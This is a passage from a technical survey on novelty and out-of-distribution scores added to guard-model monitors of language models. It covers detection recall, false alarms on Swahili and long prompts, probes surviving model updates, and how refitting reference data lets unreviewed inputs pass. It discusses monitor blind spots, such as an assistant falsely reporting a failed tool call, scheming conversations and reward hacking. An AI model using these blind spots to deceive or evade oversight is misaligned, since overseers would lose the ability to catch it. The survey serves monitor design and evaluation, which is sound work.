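The advantage of novelty scores nearly disappears when the operator can tolerate fewer false alarms. An appendix gives average recall on Gemma 2 9B at three rates:

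| FPR on familiar safe conversations | Guard alone | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33.7% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 1% | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% |
| 2% | 44.1% | 56.3% | 50.2% |

The Mahalanobis score adds 12.2 points at 2% FPR but only 1.2 at 0.5%. A few safe conversations with unusually large distances could explain the smaller gain, because they would raise the threshold for 0.5% FPR. Only about 11 safe conversations lie above that threshold, so the exact figures are also uncertain.

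At 1% FPR, the appendix lists 43.1% and 44.8% for the two combinations, while the main table lists 44.8% and 45.7%. Each appendix figure matches the main table's figure for the method one row higher, so this may be a copying error. Such an error would not affect the pattern across the three rates.

### More kinds of training data

Instead of adding a novelty score, an operator could train the guard model on more kinds of failure and hope it generalises to others. Feng and colleagues tested this by training on six of the seven held-out sets and testing on the remaining one. They compared this model with six others, each trained on one additional set, and counted a failure as detected if any of the six flagged it.

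On Gemma 2 9B, the single guard model with diverse training caught 81.6% of scheming conversations, compared with 58.4% for the six separate models together. On hidden tool calls, the figures were 40.7% and 23.5%. On most other sets, the two were similar or the separate models did better, and Feng and colleagues conclude that diversity helps only with some failures. However, the comparison favors the separate models, because each has its own 1% false-positive rate and together they may flag up to 6% of ordinary conversations.

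Diverse training also had higher average recall over the seven test sets than the original guard model with both novelty scores, at 51.8% against 39.2%. Part of this advantage comes from the similarity between the two function-calling sets, since training on one helps with the other. Without those two sets, the averages are 58.3% and 54.3%. The novelty scores still did better on jailbreaks, at 70.0% against 61.2%. An operator could use both approaches, but the benchmark includes no results for the combination.

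### Requests outside a service's scope

Guard models have an advantage here because they are fine-tuned on a related task, which shapes their activations. A company that uses a general language model for a narrow service may have only the activations of the original model, without that fine-tuning. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors for this setting. For example, an online shop's assistant should answer questions about returns and reject questions about medicine.

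The experiments used Llama 2 7B without changing its weights. The Mahalanobis score used the last layer. The paper's own detector is a linear readout, a logistic classifier on the last token's activations at whichever layer works best. The table gives the AUROC, with the FPR at 95% recall in brackets.

| In-distribution inputs | Mahalanobis | Linear readout |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 0.999 (0.5%) | 1.000 (0%) |
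| Newsgroup posts | 1.000 (0.2%) | 0.986 (0%) |
| Banking requests | 0.799 (96%) | 1.000 (0%) |
| Travel requests | 0.861 (75%) | 1.000 (0%) |
| 38 of 77 types of banking request | 0.671 (83%) | 0.958 (18%) |

The Mahalanobis score detects the far shift in the first row almost perfectly. It does much worse in the last row, where the outliers are the other 39 types of banking request, which have the same vocabulary and customers.

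The linear readout did much better on the last three rows, but Li and colleagues used some labelled outliers to fit it and others to choose its layer, while they fitted the Mahalanobis score only to supported requests. The result therefore shows that the activations contain enough information to separate the two groups, but not that a detector could find the right direction without examples of outliers. The two methods also used different layers, which confounds the comparison. In a later test, with travel requests as the supported service and banking requests as outliers, the Mahalanobis score reached 0.99 when computed at the layer chosen for the readout.

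That later test used the readout's layer for every score and set the threshold to reject about 5% of supported inputs. The readout was much less reliable in some cases. In one, it was trained with short factual questions as outliers, then had to separate newsgroup posts from pairs of sentences used in a reasoning test. Its AUROC averaged 0.75 and varied widely between runs. The Mahalanobis score had a higher AUROC, 0.84, but caught none of the outliers at the threshold, while the readout caught 40%.

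On the 77 types of banking request, the readout's AUROC fell to 0.45 and the Mahalanobis score reached 0.70. Li and colleagues don't explain why the readout had scored 0.958 on this task in the first comparison. The outliers there may have been more like the ones the readout was trained on.

They also asked another language model to paraphrase supported banking requests without changing what the customer wanted. The Mahalanobis score separated the paraphrases perfectly from the originals and rejected every paraphrase, but it rejected only 18% of the unsupported requests. The paraphrases probably share a machine-written style that affects many activations at once, while a change in what the customer wants may affect only a few.

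### Models that switch to a faulty rule

In MOOD and in most of Li and colleagues' tests, only the inputs that a detector should flag came from outside the training distribution, so it could do well by flagging anything new. Doing well is harder in experiments on "quirky" language models, because the inputs that the detector should not flag are also new.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob. For example, when a prompt with Bob's name asks whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, the model answers yes if the city is east of Greenwich. They wanted to imitate a model that encodes the correct answer but sometimes gives a different one, on questions too hard for people to check.

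Their detector works in four steps:

1. Train a probe at every layer to recognise true answers, using easy questions with Alice's name.
2. For each question, collect the probes' outputs into one vector, with one number per layer.
3. Fit a Gaussian to the vectors for Alice's easy questions.
4. Use the Mahalanobis distance to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions.

The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. AUROC was close to 1 on most tasks but lower on state capitals, science questions and book authors, where the models' behaviour in the two roles differed less. The results may be strong partly because the vector has only a few dozen numbers, all related to truth, so thousands of irrelevant directions can't dilute the score. Mallen and colleagues also tried the variant of the score that Bai and colleagues had used on chatbot prompts. It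 did slightly worse, averaging 0.88 to 0.91.

The detector might have responded only to the name, though, because every reference example contained "Alice" and every anomaly contained "Bob". Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. The detectors' reference data used only four of the Alice-like names, and the test used twelve others of each kind. With this change, the Mahalanobis score on Mistral 7B performed better on only one task, and often performed much worse.

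Johnston and colleagues tested many combinations of features and scores. The table shows the average AUROC over those combinations for eight of their ten tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City population | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemisphere | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.529 |
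| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 |

The detectors worked well on arithmetic, where several reached an AUROC of 1, but their results for Llama on the other tasks were close to chance. On three of those tasks (hemisphere, implication and science), there was little to detect because Llama hadn't learned to behave differently for the two groups of names. The Mahalanobis score averaged 0.741 for Llama across all tasks, and about 0.86 without these three. It scored between 0.96 and 1 on the five arithmetic tasks, but only 0.49 on population and 0.54 on sentiment. Llama had learned the faulty rule on both of those, so the low scores there are failures of detection.

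Changing the scoring formula made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis score and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97. No detector did well when the average activations for the two groups of names were too close together relative to their spread, as we would expect from the limit on overlapping features.

Changing the features sometimes helped more. Johnston and colleagues estimated how strongly each of the model's attention heads, which pass information between tokens, influenced its final answer. For Mistral on the implication task, the local outlier factor scored 0.513 on ordinary activations and 0.957 on these estimates. The estimates didn't consistently outperform activations, and combining the two didn't improve the average.

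The detectors also did about as well when the faulty rule happened to give the right answer. For the Mahalanobis score on Llama, the AUROC was 0.750 on questions where the two rules agreed and 0.712 where they disagreed. So at best the score detects that the model is working in a different way, not that its answer is wrong, and it may still partly reflect the kind of name in the prompt.

An operator who has already collected some unlabelled anomalies can improve on the Mahalanobis score. Johnston and colleagues tested a score based on directions in which new inputs vary more than trusted ones. It averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, compared with 0.816 and 0.741 for the Mahalanobis score. But anomalies were common in their test data, and the extra variation would be much harder to find in traffic where only one conversation in a thousand is an attack.

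### Outliers in a reward model

Reward hacking offers another test in which both groups of outputs are new. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) studies InfoRM, a reward model that compresses each answer into a representation meant to keep mainly what predicts human preferences. The researchers fitted a Gaussian to the representations of answers a chatbot gave before reinforcement learning, then computed the Mahalanobis distance for answers it gave after training on the reward.

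GPT-4 labelled the later answers that showed common signs of reward hacking. Those answers lay consistently farther from the original ones, while the other later answers stayed close. This is encouraging because distance doesn't depend on disagreement between models, so it could still rise when every member of an ensemble rewards the same flaw.

The labels limit what the result shows, because GPT-4 looked for known patterns and could have counted a subtler way of exploiting the reward as normal. The distance also measures how much training has changed the answers, so a real improvement in an unfamiliar style might look like an outlier too. The researchers also use the distance to restrain reinforcement learning. Once a chatbot has been trained to keep the distance low, a low value is weaker evidence that its answers are sound, because it may have learned to keep the distance low without giving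 sound answers.

### What the controls can separate

The four designs differ most in the inputs that the detector is supposed to leave alone.

| Experiment | Inputs to flag | Inputs to leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| MOOD, main test | Seven new kinds of harmful conversation | Safe conversations like those in training |
| *SCOPE* | Requests outside the service | Requests like those in training |
| Quirky models | Hard questions with a name that triggers the faulty rule | Hard questions with a new name that triggers correct answers |
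| InfoRM | Answers with signs of reward hacking | Other answers from the same retrained chatbot |

MOOD comes closest to testing a deployed monitor, since it measures recall at a fixed low false positive rate on a guard model's own output. But its harmful function-calling conversations differ from its safe conversations in both the deception and the presence of function calls, and a novelty score may detect only the function calls. When a call fails, the same unfamiliar error message appears whether the assistant lies about the failure or reports it honestly. Testing the score on honest reports would show how much of the recall on these conversations comes from detecting the lie.

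The quirky-model experiments include that kind of control, but the behaviour is artificial. Both studies report only AUROC, so recall at a low false-positive rate is unknown. Combining the two designs would require harmful and harmless conversations that are equally unfamiliar, and a threshold set on ordinary traffic.

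## Why unusual activations do not imply a wrong monitor

A novelty score measures how far an input's activations lie from other activations. A high score does not directly show that the input comes from outside the training distribution or that the monitor has probably misjudged it.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this mismatch has no easy fix. A feature-based score, such as Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an input's features are from the training features. A confidence score measures how uncertain the classifier is about which label to choose. The operator wants to know whether the input comes from a different distribution, but training a classifier only on the known classes doesn't require it to learn what sets other classes apart.

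### Dogs among the cats

In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of new photographs correctly. They then tested it on dogs, whose features almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats (the feature collapse described earlier). Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

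Li and colleagues tried to measure how much of the error in larger networks comes from overlapping features. Using four ImageNet classifiers, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an "oracle", on labelled features from both ordinary and OOD images, which a real detector would not have. The oracle still made mistakes on held-out images. They call its shortfall from a perfect AUROC irreducible, but that is too strong, because a non-linear classifier might separate features that a linear one can't. The true limit is set by the total variation distance between the two groups of features.

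Much of the remaining error came from irrelevant directions, which is the dilution problem described earlier. Li and colleagues computed the principal directions of the ordinary and OOD features together and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the best result. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by over ten percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

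But choosing the directions required the OOD images, and the best choice differed between datasets. With one transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD, a set of unfamiliar object categories, improved detection of those images but worsened detection of textures and wildlife photographs. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which is meant to discount irrelevant directions using only training data, helped the transformers little or not at all. A monitor's operator could likewise have activations that contain the necessary information but no way to tell which directions hold it.

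Confidence scores failed for a different reason. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is reasonable and the classifier's confidence is appropriately low. Confidence separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 models and three OOD datasets, a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary images missed 66.5% of the OOD images on average. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in text. When a language model was trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, its confidence scores failed to flag about 95% of sentence pairs taken from image captions. But those pairs use the same three labels as the training data, so the model may have classified many of them correctly.

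### What the usual remedies change

Adding a confidence score to a Mahalanobis score helped some models recognise textures but gave no clear advantage on wildlife or ImageNet-OOD. Both scores fail where the features overlap.

Outlier exposure trains the classifier to give all labels equal probability on a collection of outliers. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, this improved detection of most new categories but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar categories in an unfamiliar form. A monitor trained this way might become less able to recognise fraud in a new language, because its training would push it towards giving all labels equal probability on any unfamiliar input.

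Another option is to add an "other" class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It put bottles and cans in the "other" class but couldn't reliably do the same with hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. The extra class works when the operator can predict roughly what the outliers will look like.

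Larger models and more pretraining help, but slowly. Even with the largest model tested, which was trained on internet-scale image data, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than five points short of perfect. Some other models did unusually well for their accuracy because they were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which is also the source of the ImageNet-OOD photographs.

A density model that fits the training data better can be a worse detector. Li and colleagues illustrate this in one dimension. Ordinary inputs have a normal distribution centred on 0, and outliers have one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. The best-fitting model of the ordinary inputs is centred on 0, so it flags inputs far from 0 on either side, with an AUROC of 0.855. If we move the model's centre far to the left, it fits the data badly but flags the inputs furthest to the right, and the AUROC rises to 0.921.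 This works only because we know where the outliers are. If they were centred on −2, the shifted model's AUROC would be 0.079, and the well-fitting model's would still be 0.855.

The ideal score for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs is the ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x). Training data can only be used to estimate the denominator, so a model that fits that data better may not be better at detecting OOD inputs. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian model to the features of an ImageNet classifier. As they shrank its covariance matrix towards the identity matrix, the model fitted ordinary images less well, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily. An operator who chooses the amount of shrinkage by the model's fit to held-out training data may therefore choose too little.

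Density also reflects distinctions that the operator may not care about. Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of dogs and cats, with the dogs split evenly among 1,000 breeds and the cats among ten. Each dog breed is then a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that captures breeds will rate every dog as more unusual than any cat.

Flagging atypical inputs instead, as T3 does, requires choosing a statistic, and the same point can look typical by one statistic and extremely unusual by another. In the earlier example of a 4,096-dimensional Gaussian, the mean has length 0, whereas samples have lengths of about 64. But the average of the mean's coordinates is also 0, which is the expected value. The point (1, 1, …, 1) has the usual length of 64, but its coordinates average 1, which is 64 standard deviations from the expected value.

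Li and colleagues object to Bayesian methods because epistemic uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate. They trained a Bayesian last layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks from a network's features. With more training data, the plausible weights became more alike, and the layer got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, approaching the performance of a non-Bayesian last layer. With unlimited data, the uncertainty would disappear even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist.

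However, they used the highest class probability as the score. As data accumulate, the variance of a Bayesian linear head falls by about the same factor for every input, so it still ranks inputs the way Mahalanobis distance does and has the same faults.

### Novelty and error

Even a detector that recognised every OOD input would not tell the operator when the monitor is wrong. There are four possible cases:

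| | Monitor is right | Monitor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | It flags a fraud request like hundreds in its training data | It clears an attacker's question about a software flaw, because most such questions in training came from defenders |
| Unfamiliar input | It clears an honest report that a function call failed | It clears a false report that the failed call succeeded |

A perfect novelty detector flags every input in the bottom row and none in the top row. It catches the false report but also flags the honest one, and it misses the attacker's question. Monitor errors on familiar inputs are not rare. One guard model tested by Feng and colleagues missed about 9% of familiar harmful conversations.

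In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) measured how many of an image classifier's errors a perfect novelty detector would catch. They simulated the detector using the known source of each image, and tested it with two networks and 27 combinations of ordinary and out-of-distribution (OOD) images. When the OOD images showed new categories, the median recall was below 0.93, so the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half of these tests. Recall was lower for images with altered brightness or blur, and for images that an attacker had modified.

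The detector also rejected many correct answers. One classifier had an accuracy of 93.7% on the original photographs and 80.4% on moderately brightened ones, so a detector that rejected all the brightened photographs would discard about four correct answers for each error. Guérin and colleagues point out that nobody can say exactly how much brightening makes a photograph OOD, but it is easy to check the classifier's answer against a known label.

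These recall figures would probably be much lower in real traffic, where unfamiliar inputs are a small minority. Suppose a monitor handles 10,000 conversations, of which 200 are unfamiliar. If it is wrong on 1% of the familiar conversations and 20% of the unfamiliar ones, it makes 98 errors on the first group and 40 on the second. A perfect novelty detector flags all 200 unfamiliar conversations and catches 40 of the 138 errors, or 29%. The monitor is right about the other 160 flagged conversations, even though it is twenty times more likely to be wrong on unfamiliar conversations than on familiar ones.

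A detector that is better at spotting novel inputs isn't necessarily better at spotting the classifier's errors. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors and found that they ranked differently on the two tasks. They also tried a simple change on one detector. Before fitting it, they removed the training images that the classifier got wrong, so that the detector would not learn to treat such images as normal. Its average recall of errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77, with almost no change in precision. A monitor's operator could do the same with training conversations that the monitor misclassifies.

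*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with aircraft that land by camera, also treats OOD detection as a rough proxy for error detection. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) suggests checking instead whether the network's internal representation contains the features that its output relies on, and discarding the prediction if they are absent. This makes sense for a camera that should always have a runway in view, but it would be harder to apply to a harm monitor, because harmful features should be absent when a conversation is harmless.

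### Rulers on skin images

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, tested the same detectors on two tasks, detecting OOD images and detecting wrong diagnoses. They trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasound images without written annotations, then used 478 other images that did contain a ruler or annotations as the OOD images. The table compares the AUROCs of the classifier's confidence (its highest class probability) and the Mahalanobis score on each task.

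| Images and network | OOD images: confidence | OOD images: Mahalanobis | Errors: confidence | Errors: Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet18 | 0.493 | 0.769 | 0.640 | 0.621 |
| Skin, VGG16 | 0.519 | 0.725 | 0.620 | 0.578 |
| Breast, ResNet18 | 0.558 | 0.771 | 0.663 | 0.527 |
| Breast, VGG16 | 0.524 | 0.725 | 0.624 | 0.522 |

Mahalanobis distance was much better than confidence at finding the OOD images but worse at finding errors. Neither found errors well, and for ResNet18 on skin images the difference was small. The Mahalanobis scores came from an early layer, where rulers are easiest to detect, but Anthony and Kamnitsas say that the distance predicted errors less well than confidence did at every layer they tried.

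Two broader comparisons also support using plain confidence to detect errors. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found that no advanced score consistently beat plain confidence, and that methods known to improve OOD detection did not necessarily find more errors on familiar images. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) reached a similar conclusion across a range of realistic failure causes.

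But counting errors can also mislead. Anthony and Kamnitsas edited each OOD image to remove the ruler or annotations, then compared the classifier's diagnoses before and after the edit. Some diagnoses were correct only when the artefact was present. Discarding low-confidence predictions improved accuracy, but these diagnoses then made up a larger share of the remaining predictions on OOD images. An evaluation that counts errors treats them as correct, although they could become errors if rulers appeared on different kinds of images.

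Discarding images with a high Mahalanobis distance removed more of the OOD images but sometimes lowered accuracy. Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend applying both filters in turn. This rejected more images, but the remaining predictions were more accurate and less influenced by artefacts.

### Detecting outliers without assumptions

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, use learning theory to study whether an algorithm trained only on ordinary examples can detect every kind of outlier. They call the problem learnable if a single algorithm approaches the best achievable performance, as its training data grow, for every combination of ordinary and outlier distributions in some allowed set. If the set includes all combinations, the problem is not learnable, whether performance is measured by error rate or AUROC. One obstacle is that ordinary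 inputs and outliers can have the same features. The best decision then depends on how common each is among inputs with those features, but the training data contain no outliers from which to estimate this.

A detector can fail even when ordinary inputs and outliers never overlap. Suppose ordinary inputs can take any of a million values, all equally likely, and outliers only take other values. After 1,000 training examples, the detector has seen at most 1,000 of the million. It must either accept unseen values, which lets outliers through, or reject them, which flags nearly all ordinary inputs. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves a general version of this result. If a share α of inputs are outliers, then for any algorithm there is a case without overlap in which its expected error rate is at least α(1 − α). For α =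 1%, this bound is 0.99%, barely below the 1% error rate of a detector that never flags anything.

The problem becomes learnable if outliers always lie more than some known distance τ from every ordinary input. Using the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1, the detector accepts a new input if it is within τ of a training example and flags it otherwise. The detector never accepts an outlier, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. Garov and Chaudhuri obtain similar results when outliers and ordinary inputs don't overlap and the density of at least one group changes smoothly, no faster than a known rate.

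The operator has to know τ, which may be close to zero in feature space, as the overlap between dogs and cats shows. The detector may also need more data than anyone could collect. If ordinary inputs are spread evenly through a 100-dimensional ball of radius 2τ, each training example covers at most 1/2¹⁰⁰ of the volume, so covering half of it takes at least 6 × 10²⁹ examples. The method is practical only if the data occupy a far smaller region, such as a few tight clusters.

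Fang and colleagues conclude that no detector will work everywhere and that different situations need different detectors. Garov and Chaudhuri are more hopeful, because real data may be easier to handle than the worst cases in the proofs. The two views are compatible, since the theorems rule out a guarantee against all outliers but don't show how well a given detector will do on a particular kind of input, such as a new language.

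### Why unfamiliar inputs may still deserve a flag

The airplane, cat and truck network learned all its features from three labels. A probe on a language model has much better features to use, because the model learned them by predicting a vast amount of varied text. That text probably also included passages similar to much of what is unlike the monitor's training data, which may help in the way that ImageNet-21K helped some image models. Li and colleagues accept that extensive pretraining generally improves detection. But a model with more features also has more irrelevant directions, and in their tests these still accounted for much of the error in large models.

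Li and colleagues also set a demanding standard by requiring a detector to identify any input from a different distribution. An operator may be satisfied with a detector that catches some additional harm with acceptable tradeoffs. The rise in average recall from 39% to 45% in MOOD meets this lower standard, although most of the held-out failures still went undetected. A novelty score can catch additional harm even if it predicts the guard model's errors poorly.

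Finally, the operator may want to review an unfamiliar input even if the monitor judged it correctly. Guérin and colleagues can count errors because their benchmarks come with correct labels. A new kind of live traffic has no labels until someone examines it, so the operator doesn't know how often the monitor is wrong on it. The monitor may also be right for a bad reason, like the diagnoses that depended on a ruler. A guard model that has learned to treat all function calls as safe will correctly clear an honest report of a failed call, but it will also clear a dishonest one. A reviewer who sees the honest report first may be able to fix this gap before a dishonest report arrives.

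## False alarms on harmless new inputs

A threshold that flags 1% of the calibration set controls the false positive rate (FPR) only for inputs like those in that set. Live traffic also contains benign novelty, meaning harmless inputs unlike the training data. Suppose benign novelty makes up 2% of harmless traffic and the monitor flags 90% of it. This adds 1.8 percentage points to the FPR. The other 98% of harmless traffic, flagged at a rate of 1%, adds 0.98 points. The total FPR is then 2.78%, and almost two thirds of the false alarms come from benign novelty.

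In general, if a share b of harmless traffic is new and the monitor flags a share β of it, the FPR is

(1 − b)α + bβ,

where α is the nominal rate. The calibration set measures α but gives no information about b or β.

*Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a detector that looked for injected instructions by comparing a language model's responses with a statistical baseline. The detector had an AUROC of 0.82 on held-out data, but it flagged 92% of harmless responses once the inputs were realistically varied. Comparing each response only with the baseline for the same test prompt reduced the false alarm rate to 30%, which is still far too high for most services.

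### Safe conversations in Swahili

Feng and colleagues included a test of harmless new inputs in MOOD. They machine-translated 500 safe conversations from the in-distribution test data into Swahili and kept the 1% thresholds from the main tests. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B, with average recall on the harmful test sets for comparison.

| Monitor | Average recall | Safe Swahili conversations flagged |
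|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 38.8% | 0% |
| Guard + a general model's stated uncertainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |
| Guard + perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis, 20 Swahili examples added | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The Mahalanobis score had 1.7 points higher recall than perplexity but flagged nine times as many Swahili conversations. Asking a general model to rate its own certainty caused almost no extra alarms, but it improved recall by less than three points on every base model except the smallest, where it reduced recall.

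The guard model's 0% false alarm rate on Swahili doesn't show that it can distinguish harmful Swahili text from harmless text, because a model that rated all Swahili text as safe would get the same rate. MOOD has no harmful Swahili conversations to test this.

### How twenty examples change the distance

The result in the last row of the table is possible because twenty examples among tens of thousands can change the covariance a great deal, even though they barely move the mean. An example's effect on the variance grows with the square of its distance from the mean.

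Suppose the Gaussian is fitted to 50,000 conversations, and Swahili conversations lie 100 standard deviations away in a direction where the variance is 1. Adding 20 of them to the fitting data moves the mean by only 0.04, but it raises the variance in that direction by about (20/50,000) × 100² = 4, from 1 to 5. The language difference then adds about 2,000 to the squared distance, down from 10,000.

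More generally, if the operator adds m similar examples to N existing ones, a squared distance of D² at that point falls to about

D² / (1 + mD²/N).

The result is always below N/m, which is 2,500 here, however far away the examples were.

Feng and colleagues report that typical Mahalanobis distances range from 50 to 100. An English conversation at distance 60 has a squared distance of 3,600. In the example, its Swahili translation would have a squared distance of 13,600, or a distance of 117. After the additions, the translation's squared distance would fall to 5,600 and its distance to 75, well within the typical range.

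Twenty examples are enough only if Swahili conversations differ from English ones in much the same direction. Differences in directions the 20 examples don't cover would remain, which may explain some of the 7.6%. With a nearest-neighbour score, by contrast, each added example makes only the inputs near it look familiar. If k is larger than 20, a new Swahili conversation's k-th nearest neighbour is still an English one.

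Recall stayed at 44.8%, but none of the harmful test sets is in Swahili, so this figure doesn't show whether the monitor still catches harmful Swahili conversations. Before the additions, it would probably have flagged most of them simply for being in Swahili. After the additions, their distance scores fall as much as those of harmless Swahili conversations, so catching them depends mainly on the guard model.

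The translations also cover the same topics as the English originals and probably share a machine-translated style. People who write in Swahili may mix it with English, use slang or ask about local laws. An operator who added 20 machine translations could still see many false alarms on these users' conversations.

### Where benign novelty comes from

An operator can list the languages a service supports and collect examples of each. Other kinds of harmless new input are harder to anticipate, and they can cause false alarms even in a monitor without a novelty score.

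Kramár and colleagues used short prompts to choose the thresholds for their cyberattack probes. One probe flagged 1.12% of short harmless prompts but 82.14% of harmless prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens. The probe relies on the highest token scores, and a longer prompt has more tokens that could score high. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of causing an alarm, a 1,000-token prompt would be flagged 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time.

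The selected probe averages scores over ten-token windows and takes the highest average. Its false-positive rate (FPR) rose only from 0.7% to 1.23%. Another type of probe, trained on long prompts, had an FPR of 1.17% on them, but its training cost 22 times as much.

New tools bring unfamiliar message formats, such as error reports, and new products bring different users and tasks. Kramár and colleagues took ordinary training traffic from one Google product and test traffic from another, so their false alarm rates reflect one such change. An operator can do the same by excluding all traffic from one product or tool from the training data, then testing the monitor on that traffic.

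Updating the monitored model can make ordinary conversations look new, because the same text then produces different activations. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models and tested the unchanged probes after 12 kinds of model update. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision, reduced the probes' AUROC by at least 0.05 in about 2% of cases. LoRA fine-tuning did so in 43% of cases, and fine-tuning a quantized model in 54%.

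Probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that separated unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Realigning the new activations, which requires no labels, repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The new activations therefore still contained the information, but along a different direction from the one the old probe used. Duan measured AUROC and recall at fixed FPRs, so the results don't show how many false alarms the old thresholds would cause.

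A novelty score may be more sensitive to updates than a probe is, because it responds to activation changes in any direction. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions, an update that shifted activations by 0.3 standard deviations in every direction would push about 94% of ordinary inputs past a threshold meant to flag 1%.

The operator can avoid this by running the reference conversations through the updated model and refitting the Gaussian. This needs no new labels, but the operator must have kept the text of the conversations as well as their activations.

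### Who bears the cost

If the system only logs a flagged conversation, a false alarm wastes some of a reviewer's time. If it holds the conversation for a slower check, the user has to wait, and if it blocks the response, the user gets no answer. When harmless but unfamiliar inputs cause the false alarms, these problems fall mostly on particular groups of people.

Suppose Swahili makes up 0.1% of a service's traffic. Flagging 98.4% of it raises the overall false positive rate only from 1% to about 1.1%, which an operator could easily overlook. But if the system blocks flagged conversations, the service is almost unusable in Swahili. To notice this, the operator needs to measure the false positive rate separately for each language, product and tool.

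Gao found that a monitor using text and metadata flagged 2.7% of harmless AgentDojo cases overall but 14.3% of those in the Slack tool environment. The exact rates are very uncertain because there were only two false alarms, but both were in Slack.

Developers sometimes deliberately accept more false alarms for one group of users than for another. When choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues weighted the FPR on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks, and 25 times as heavily as the FPR on harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. Their selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.71% of short harmless security questions. Security professionals and students would therefore encounter false alarms much more often than other users.

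A novelty score doesn't measure harm, so blocking an input based on that score alone is hard to justify for most services. Logging the input or running a second check does less damage if the input is harmless.

### Adding verified inputs to the reference data

Feng and colleagues suggest that developers add harmless anomalies to the reference data after verifying them. The whole procedure has four steps:

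1. Have people review flagged inputs and identify the harmless ones.
2. Add some of these to the reference data, and keep others for calibration and testing.
3. Fit the mean and covariance again.
4. Reset the threshold, then measure FPR and recall separately on the new kind of input.

Skipping the first step can make false alarms permanent. *AdaptiveGuard* treats inputs with a high Mahalanobis distance as new jailbreaks and automatically updates its guard model on them. This helps if the unfamiliar inputs are attacks, as in its main tests. On ordinary traffic, the updates could train the guard model to block prompts in a new language or from a new product's users. The guard model kept an F1 score of about 85% on familiar prompts after its updates, but that score doesn't measure how it handles harmless new ones.

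Human review can also be used to adjust the threshold without changing the reference data. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, have experts label every flagged input and a random sample of the accepted ones. If the sample is 5%, each OOD input found in it counts as 20. This gives an unbiased estimate of the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts. (They call these false positives, the reverse of the usage here.)

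The system first sends every input to experts. It relaxes the threshold only when an upper confidence bound on that share is below a target, such as 5%. The guarantee assumes that the traffic doesn't change, and the start-up period is long if OOD inputs are rare. The experts judge whether an input is unfamiliar, while a monitor's reviewers need to judge whether it is harmful.

Raising the threshold would reduce alarms on Swahili, but it would also make the monitor accept attacks that are equally far from the training data in other directions. Refitting is more selective, but the random sample used by Vishwakarma and colleagues would still be useful afterward, because it can reveal harmful inputs that the monitor has started to accept.

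### What a refit lets through

Refitting can make the monitor accept inputs that no reviewer has seen. Suppose 10,000 reference examples form a round cloud centred on (0, 0), with variance 1 in each direction, and the threshold is a distance of 5. Reviewers find that inputs at (0, 40) are harmless. The operator adds 500 of them to the reference set, which raises the variance along the second axis to about 74.

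| Input | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 40), verified as harmless | 40 | 4.4 |
| (0, 20), never reviewed | 20 | 2.1 |
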